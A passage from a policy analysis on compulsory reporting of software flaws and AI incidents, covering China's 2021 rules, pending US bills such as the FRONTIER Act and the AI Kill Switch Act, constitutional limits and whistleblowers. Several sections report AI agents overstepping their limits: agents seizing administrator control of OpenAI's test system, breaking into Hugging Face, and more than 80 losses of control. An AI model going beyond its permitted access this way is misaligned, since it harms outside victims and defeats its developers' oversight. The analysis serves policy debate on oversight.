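In practice, the ministry has expected more than the text suggests. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company followed ordinary coordinated disclosure by privately telling the Apache Software Foundation about a dangerous flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool used in software around the world. The ministry suspended a cyber security partnership with the company for six months because the company hadn't promptly reported the flaw to the ministry. Alibaba didn't make Log4j, though it may have counted as the maker of products that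 contained it.

### Do the reports reach China's spies?

*Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, found that China's industry ministry shares the reports it receives with the national computer emergency team. The study drew on Chinese regulations, official websites and the reporting systems themselves. The team's partners include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence agency behind many of China's hacking operations.

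The intelligence agency also runs its own vulnerability database, which companies support in exchange for official recognition. Cary and Del Rosso counted 151 such companies with at least 1,190 researchers. Under the membership quotas, these companies would submit at least 1,955 flaws a year, including at least 141 critical ones. These submissions are separate from the 48-hour reporting duty, so they can't be used to estimate how many flaws companies report under the 2021 rules.

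This is good evidence that China's spies can get the reports, but it is much harder to show that they use them. Microsoft wrote in 2022 that Chinese groups' increased use of zero-days during the previous year "likely" reflected the new rules. But its examples included a July 2021 attack on SolarWinds software, before the rules took effect.

Counts of known attacks don't show a clear jump. The security company Mandiant, later part of Google, attributed eight zero-days to Chinese state groups in 2021 and seven in 2022. Google's later reports gave 12 for 2023 and five for 2024. The numbers are small, they include only the attacks that investigators detected and could attribute, and the counting methods changed, so the counts are consistent with either a real effect or none.

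Microsoft gives some security companies early details of flaws so they can prepare defences. In the summer of 2025, hackers began exploiting flaws in its SharePoint software a day before the patch came out. Microsoft blamed Chinese groups and investigated whether the early details had leaked. It then restricted what it shared with companies in countries that require them to report flaws to the government. No public evidence shows that a report under the 2021 rules caused the attacks, but Microsoft evidently thought the risk was serious.

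It is also hard to tell whether the rules changed disclosure. The obvious measure is the number of Chinese researchers whom foreign companies credit for finding flaws, but researchers can ask to stay anonymous. In 2018 China had also already discouraged them from entering foreign hacking contests, so a fall after 2021 could have several causes. The evidence of interference before the rules is firmer. In 2018 the security company Recorded Future found that the intelligence agency had changed the publication dates of at least 267 flaws in its database, apparently to hide earlier delays.

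### One store of unfixed flaws

When a government collects unfixed flaws in one place, hackers could steal them, even if the government itself has no wish to spy. In 2013 hackers broke into Microsoft's internal database of unfixed bugs, former employees told Reuters in 2017. In early 2024 hackers got into two of CISA's systems through flaws in products from Ivanti, a software company.

The Treasury's clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, launched in mid-July 2026 and faces the same danger. It receives reports through VINCE, a system run by the Carnegie Mellon institute that houses CERT/CC, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, asked why attackers would bother with a thousand separate software projects if they could hit "the bug jackpot all in one place".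 She also said CERT/CC lacked the analysts for a programme of this size, so reports could sit there for weeks or months. Such delays would make the store more dangerous by leaving more unfixed flaws in it.

The clearinghouse will probably hold only a small share of all known flaws. Dan Lorenc of the security company Chainguard told Cybersecurity Dive that people would still go to the product's maker first, and to the clearinghouse when a flaw needs national coordination. Flaws that need national coordination are also the ones an attacker would most want.

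Dozens of security experts raised similar objections to a draft of the Cyber Resilience Act in 2023. They warned that many government agencies could gain access to a running list of unfixed flaws. They wanted makers to report flaws only after a fix was available, and they wanted a ban on using the reports for spying. The final act lets national teams delay passing on sensitive details, but it requires the first report before a fix exists and doesn't explicitly ban using the reports for intelligence.

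### Choices for an American reporting duty

The table shows how the three systems for handling flaws differ.

| | United States: equities process | EU: Cyber Resilience Act | China: 2021 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Federal agencies | Makers | Makers |
| Which flaws | Those the public and the maker don't know about | Those attackers have exploited | Any flaw in the maker's product |
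| First deadline | No fixed number of days | 24 hours | 48 hours |
| First recipient | A secretariat at the NSA | A national response team and ENISA | The industry ministry |
| Before a fix? | Yes | Yes, if no fix exists yet | Yes, if no fix exists yet |

The United States, the European Union and China do not require frontier developers to report every flaw their models find in someone else's product. If Congress wants the government to learn of those flaws before attackers use them, it must require whoever discovers them to report them. The requirement would also need a high threshold to avoid swamping CISA, perhaps covering only severe flaws in software that infrastructure depends on.

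For the pump software, the first report would need to give CISA only the product, the affected versions, the severity and when the developer told the maker. CISA could start looking for exposed utilities with those details, without the exploit code. Leaving out the code would make a stolen report less useful to an attacker, but the report could still do harm, because an attacker who knows which product to examine can have an AI model search for the flaw.

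Reporting most flaws only after they are fixed would be safer and would still help CISA get patches to the utilities that need them. The rule should make an exception when attackers are already using a flaw, or when a utility could protect itself by taking the pumps' controls off the internet. Always waiting for a fix would also fail for encryption, where replacing a weak method can take years.

Sending reports to a defensive agency is better than sending them to an intelligence agency, but it doesn't determine who will use them. In China, product makers report to an industry ministry, and their reports can still reach the country's intelligence services. If a new US reporting duty copied CIRCIA's 24-hour sharing rule, the NSA could receive reports of unfixed flaws within a day. CISA would need the NSA's mathematicians to assess an encryption weakness anyway. Congress could allow that sharing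 and still forbid any agency to use a flaw from a developer's report for spying, unless the agency can show it had already found the flaw.

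## Bills in Congress to make reporting compulsory

The most detailed AI safety bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July 2026. It would require developers to report their own security failures to the federal government within three days, but not the flaws their models find in other companies' software. Other proposals rely more on government testing or on orders to shut models down.

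| Proposal | What developers would have to do | Department with the main role | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Report incidents, send quarterly risk summaries, publish safety frameworks, undergo audits | Commerce | Introduced in the House, July 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Report incidents, adopt safety frameworks | Not named in the sponsors' announcement | Outline released, November 2026 |
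| AI Kill Switch Act | Report incidents, keep a working way to slow or stop their models | Homeland Security | Introduced in the House, July 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Submit models for testing before deploying them | Energy | Introduced in the Senate, September 2025 |

Bills that haven't passed will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses, but a bill will still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house. Smalley described the White House as steadfastly opposed to regulating AI.

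### The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour rule

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations to report critical safety incidents. It uses nearly the same four kinds of incident as California's SB 53, but a theft of weights or a loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that three of the four triggers require no harm.

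A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident after it had good reason to believe one had happened. An earlier draft allowed 15 days. The report would go through a confidential channel to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and only staff who needed the information could read it. If someone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately, so a company that hid an incident for a month could owe about $30 million.

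On July 5 OpenAI's staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of part of the company's test system. If the bill had been law and this had counted as a loss of control, OpenAI would have had to report it by July 8, three days before the break-ins at Hugging Face began. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, and OpenAI could have argued that it still had control because it was running the test and could stop it. Anthropic's incidents would be even harder to classify, because the company had left an internet connection open by mistake. Congress could settle both cases by requiring a report whenever a model goes beyond the access its developer meant it to have.

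The bill would also give Commerce more capability results than California gets. Normally every three months, developers above certain revenue and spending levels would send the department a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. A developer that published a redacted risk assessment would have to send Commerce the full version. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes help with developing a "cyber weapon", whereas California's covers a cyberattack only if a model carries it out without meaningful supervision.

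The reporting requirements are weakest on misuse. The Chinese espionage campaign of 2025 caused no known deaths or damage on a catastrophic scale, so Anthropic wouldn't have had to report it. The unauthorised use of Mythos in April might not have required a report either, because the users reportedly got access to the model but not to its weights.

From 2028, Commerce would send Congress only anonymised totals, once a year, whereas CIRCIA provides for monthly briefings. A committee that wanted to know about a specific incident, such as the one at OpenAI on July 5, would still have to ask for details.

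State attorneys general could choose to receive the incident reports and could sue over violations. In exchange, states couldn't impose their own incident-reporting duties on developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Lori Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what this clause targets. Trahan had released the earlier draft with Obernolte in June. FAI, a Washington think tank, says in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* that the draft ran to nearly 300 pages and drew heavy criticism for overriding state laws.

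### An outline, a kill switch and a testing programme

The SAFE AI Act, by contrast, would let states go further than the federal rules. Its sponsors are Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat. Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". Developers would have to report incidents and would face civil penalties for violations, and the government could stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. The announcement gives no reporting deadline, and Beyer said the sponsors were still taking advice on the text. Johnson reported that developers would also have to disclose how they use AI to do research and development autonomously.

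Representatives Ted Lieu (D-CA) and Nathaniel Moran (R-TX) introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents were behind the Hugging Face breach. The bill would require companies to report incidents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident sparks bipartisan bill* (2026). It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system that can cause catastrophic harm, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). To use that power, the secretary would depend on the reports to learn of dangers known only to the company.

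The FRONTIER Act has a similar emergency power but gives it to the Commerce Department. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, unless the department made a new finding of danger. No other federal official could restrict a model on the same grounds, so Congress would have to choose between the two departments.

The FRONTIER Act would also guard against a company staying quiet about a risk. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed private organisation to assess their safety work, with access to unredacted records. If that organisation concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. This is probably the bill's best idea, since the warning wouldn't depend on the company's own judgement. But few organisations can do this work yet. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the group Morgan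 Plummer represents, argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that the government should do these assessments itself until a proper market develops.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's Risk Evaluation Act would have the Energy Department run a testing programme for advanced AI systems, and a developer couldn't deploy such a system until it had met the programme's requirements (Nextgov, *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, 2025). ObjectSecurity, a security company, puts the penalty at a minimum of $1 million a day. MIRI, a research institute that worries about superintelligent AI, notes in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* that Congress would receive a detailed recommendation for permanent oversight within 360 days.

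The department's own test results would tell officials much more about a model's abilities than a company's summary would. But a ban on deployment would do little to restrict a research model that the company never plans to release, such as the stronger of the two OpenAI models in the Hugging Face case. In September 2026 the senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

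Other senators had narrower plans that month. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* that one measure would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure rules for certain AI companies. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described talks about letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

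Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, doesn't appear to have published a bill that would make developers report. In September, his committee warned in a 103-page threat report that AI could help attackers scout targets and find flaws faster (House, 2026, *Garbarino report warns of AI-driven national security risks*). Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, responded that the administration's 2027 budget plan would remove another 900 positions from CISA. That would make it harder to send new reports to the agency, even if the law required them.

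The annual defence bill may be the fastest way to enact any of these ideas, because Congress passes one nearly every year. The yearly intelligence bill would be a natural place to settle whether the NSA must tell Congress when a developer reports a finding to it.

### The December 2 hearing: new duties or existing law?

At the December 2 hearing, Plummer wanted Congress to require developers to test models for dangerous cyber abilities before releasing them, report serious incidents, and give independent evaluators access. Representative Eric Burlison and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute wanted the government to use existing laws first.

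Plummer's argument assumes that companies won't volunteer enough. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups complained that developers had not been "fully transparent" about losing control of models they hadn't released. The evidence mostly supports them. OpenAI's figure of more than 80 such incidents came out through California's subpoena, not the letters from Congress. The encryption findings are a counterexample, because Anthropic and OpenAI apparently took them to the NSA without a legal duty to. But companies can more easily volunteer findings like these, which show how capable their models are, than incidents that reveal their own carelessness.

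Plummer is also right that existing law leaves a gap. White reports in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* that Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology told the hearing that private companies' incidents "might be reported in some soda straw way" until CISA puts CIRCIA into effect. Even after that, CIRCIA would mostly require reports from the victims of break-ins, not from the developers whose agents caused them.

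The anti-hacking law that Burlison named is a poor substitute for a reporting requirement, because it punishes people after the fact and requires intent. Hawley has suggested amending it to make developers criminally liable for their agents' hacks, according to Johnson. This would fill a gap in liability but give companies an even stronger reason not to report.

Burlison's worry about slow regulation is better founded. Congress passed CIRCIA in 2022, and the rule implementing it still isn't final. The FRONTIER Act partly avoids this problem because the bill itself sets the triggers and the 72-hour deadline for reporting. Commerce would have 180 days to open the reporting channel, but developers wouldn't have to wait for a long rulemaking to define an incident.

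Chilson relied mainly on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. But he could accept "a clearly defined duty to reasonably mitigate grave risks from frontier AI" if existing law gave developers too little reason to avoid catastrophes.

In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court let the Federal Trade Commission treat a hotel company's poor data security as an unfair practice. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), another appeals court threw out a commission order requiring LabMD to run a reasonable security programme, because the order didn't specify what the company had to do. A general demand for "reasonable care" in testing AI agents could fail for the same reason.

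Section 6(b) of the same act fits the information problem better, because it lets the commission order companies to file annual or special reports even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024 the commission used this power to question OpenAI, Anthropic and three large technology companies about their investments and partnerships. It could also order every frontier developer to list each time in the past year that a model had exceeded its permissions. Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI much the same question in August, but his request had no legal force.

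This is the best argument for using existing law first, and Congress could urge the commission to do it now. But the commission works mainly on consumer protection and competition, and it would have to decide to ask for the information. Its reports on past incidents could show how common they are, but would come far too late to warn a company like Hugging Face in the few days before agents broke in.

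### Would a reporting duty be constitutional?

A confidential incident report to an agency would be much easier to defend in court than a requirement to publish a statement about risk.

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak, but courts more readily uphold requirements to disclose plain facts. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require factual, uncontroversial information in a lawyer's advertising. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), it refused to apply the lenient test from *Zauderer* to a California law that made pregnancy centres post notices about state-funded services, including abortion. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to tell the state how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation, in reports that the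 state would publish.

Developers could use the last two cases to challenge the parts of the FRONTIER Act that would require them to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk. They might argue that a model's level of danger is a matter of opinion. The government would reply that test results are facts about a product. The government has the better argument about the results themselves, but not necessarily about conclusions on what might happen. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had flagged the June draft's implications for free expression for further study.

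A company has a weaker First Amendment objection to compulsory reporting when only the government receives the report. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), an investment manager objected to reporting its holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission. An appeals court rejected its First Amendment claim, partly because the report would go to the commission and not the public.

Courts can still strike down a reporting requirement that keeps the reports confidential. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's demand that charities confidentially disclose their major donors. The state collected donor lists from tens of thousands of charities but rarely used them, and it had accidentally put nearly 2,000 of the confidential forms online. The case concerned the freedom to support a cause in private, which an AI company can't easily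 claim, but it is still a good reason for caution about letting every state attorney general receive the FRONTIER Act's incident reports.

*NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) is closer to the AI bills. An appeals court blocked a California requirement for websites to report to the state on whether their services could expose children to harmful content. The court objected to making companies judge other people's speech, but suggested that reports on other kinds of risk might be acceptable. A report that an AI agent reached an outside server on a certain date would be well within what the court seemed willing to allow.

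Trade secrets raise a different problem because they count as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker had given the government its test data. The Supreme Court held that the government might owe compensation if it disclosed data it had promised to keep secret, but not if the company had submitted the data knowing it could be disclosed. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that let the state publish cigarette makers' secret ingredient lists.

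Both cases suggest that the government can collect secrets fairly freely as long as it protects them. Federal employees commit a crime if they reveal trade secrets without authority. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would test the principle most severely, because the Energy Department could ask for a model's code, training data and weights, none of which an incident report needs.

The Fourth Amendment's limits on searches also protect businesses. But in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court upheld an order for compliance reports, saying that an agency can demand information if it has the authority, the demand is clear enough and the information is relevant. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), it upheld a requirement that banks report large cash transactions. These cases strongly support a duty to report defined incidents. A company also couldn't refuse to report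 by invoking the privilege against self-incrimination, which only individuals have.

In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let police inspect hotels' guest records on the spot, because hotels had no chance to contest the demand before a neutral decision-maker first. In 2019 a federal judge blocked a New York City law that required monthly data on Airbnb's hosts. Courts could likewise block a law on AI misuse that required a developer to hand over data on all its customers. Congress would run less legal risk by requiring reports only on accounts that the developer had already banned for attacking someone.

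### Setting the threshold

A low threshold could bring an agency more reports than it can handle, but this risk depends on the kind of finding. OpenAI, one of the largest developers, counted more than 80 losses of control. If every developer reported at a similar rate, Commerce might receive a few hundred reports, which a small office could read. Flaws in third-party software could produce many more, because Anthropic alone knew of thousands that were unpatched in April. Congress can therefore set a fairly low threshold for developer incidents but needs a high one for third-party flaws.

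The FRONTIER Act's threshold is too high to guarantee that the government would have heard about the encryption weaknesses. They wouldn't have been a critical safety incident under the bill, because nobody had stolen a model's weights, no model had escaped or deceived its developer, and no catastrophe had happened. A developer might have mentioned them in a quarterly summary as possible help with a cyber weapon, but only if it had first concluded that they could lead to harm on a catastrophic scale, which the bill defines with the same figures as California. Even then, the government might not have heard for three months.

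Congress could also require developers to report certain findings whether or not they have caused harm. For example, a developer might have to tell the government within a few days when its model significantly weakens an encryption standard that federal agencies use. The first notice could name the standard and leave out the mathematics. Few results would qualify. Anthropic's published attacks on HAWK and a shortened version of AES wouldn't have, because neither affected a system in use. Academic cryptographers often publish similar results, so the duty should apply only to developers and shouldn't stop anyone from publishing. Courts are much more hostile to bans on publication than to requirements to notify an agency.

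The FRONTIER Act's computing threshold for covered models could also become outdated as training gets more efficient. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest of those rates, a model that takes slightly more than 10²⁶ operations to train today could take about a third as many next year, and so fall outside the Act while being just as dangerous.

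The under secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so Congress would have to pass another law to cover such models again. The sponsors presumably wanted to spare smaller companies, but the spending and revenue thresholds already exempt some of them. It would be better to let officials lower the computing threshold too, or to cover any model that shows dangerous cyber abilities in testing.

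### Whistleblowers

If a company breaks a reporting law by keeping quiet, officials may find out only from an employee. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public, including a company's engineers, send Commerce a confidential incident report. But the under secretary would have to review only developers' reports, not the public's. The official summary of the bill's nine sections mentions no protection for employees against retaliation. The June draft did have whistleblower protections, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the privacy think tank FPF.

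ARI's September letter cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" as a reason for the Senate to act. Yet the groups left whistleblower protection out of their minimum demands and listed it among other measures that deserved attention. That seems a mistake, because a duty to report is hard to enforce if the only people who know about a violation risk their careers by disclosing it. Until 2024, people leaving OpenAI had to sign agreements that put their vested shares at risk if they criticised the company.

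Existing federal law gives limited protection to employees who tell the government about incidents. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a company can't sue an employee for giving a trade secret to a government official in confidence to report a suspected violation of law, but the Act doesn't stop the company from firing the employee. The protection also covers only reports of suspected violations, and if no law requires a company to report an incident, staying silent about it usually isn't a violation. A reporting duty would therefore give employees more protection and officials more information.

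A separate bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further by protecting employees who tell regulators or Congress that a company has failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety or national security, even if the company has broken no law. An employee who lost a job for doing so could get it back, with double the lost pay. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025. Obernolte co-sponsored the House version, which may be why he left whistleblower protection out of the FRONTIER Act.

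Under that bill, an OpenAI engineer alarmed by the July 5 takeover could have reported it to CISA or a congressional committee that day. A mathematician whose employer was keeping an encryption weakness secret could do the same. But whistleblowers can't report what nobody has noticed, and Anthropic didn't discover its April break-in until July. The FRONTIER Act would address this only indirectly, by requiring large developers to publish and follow a plan for identifying incidents.
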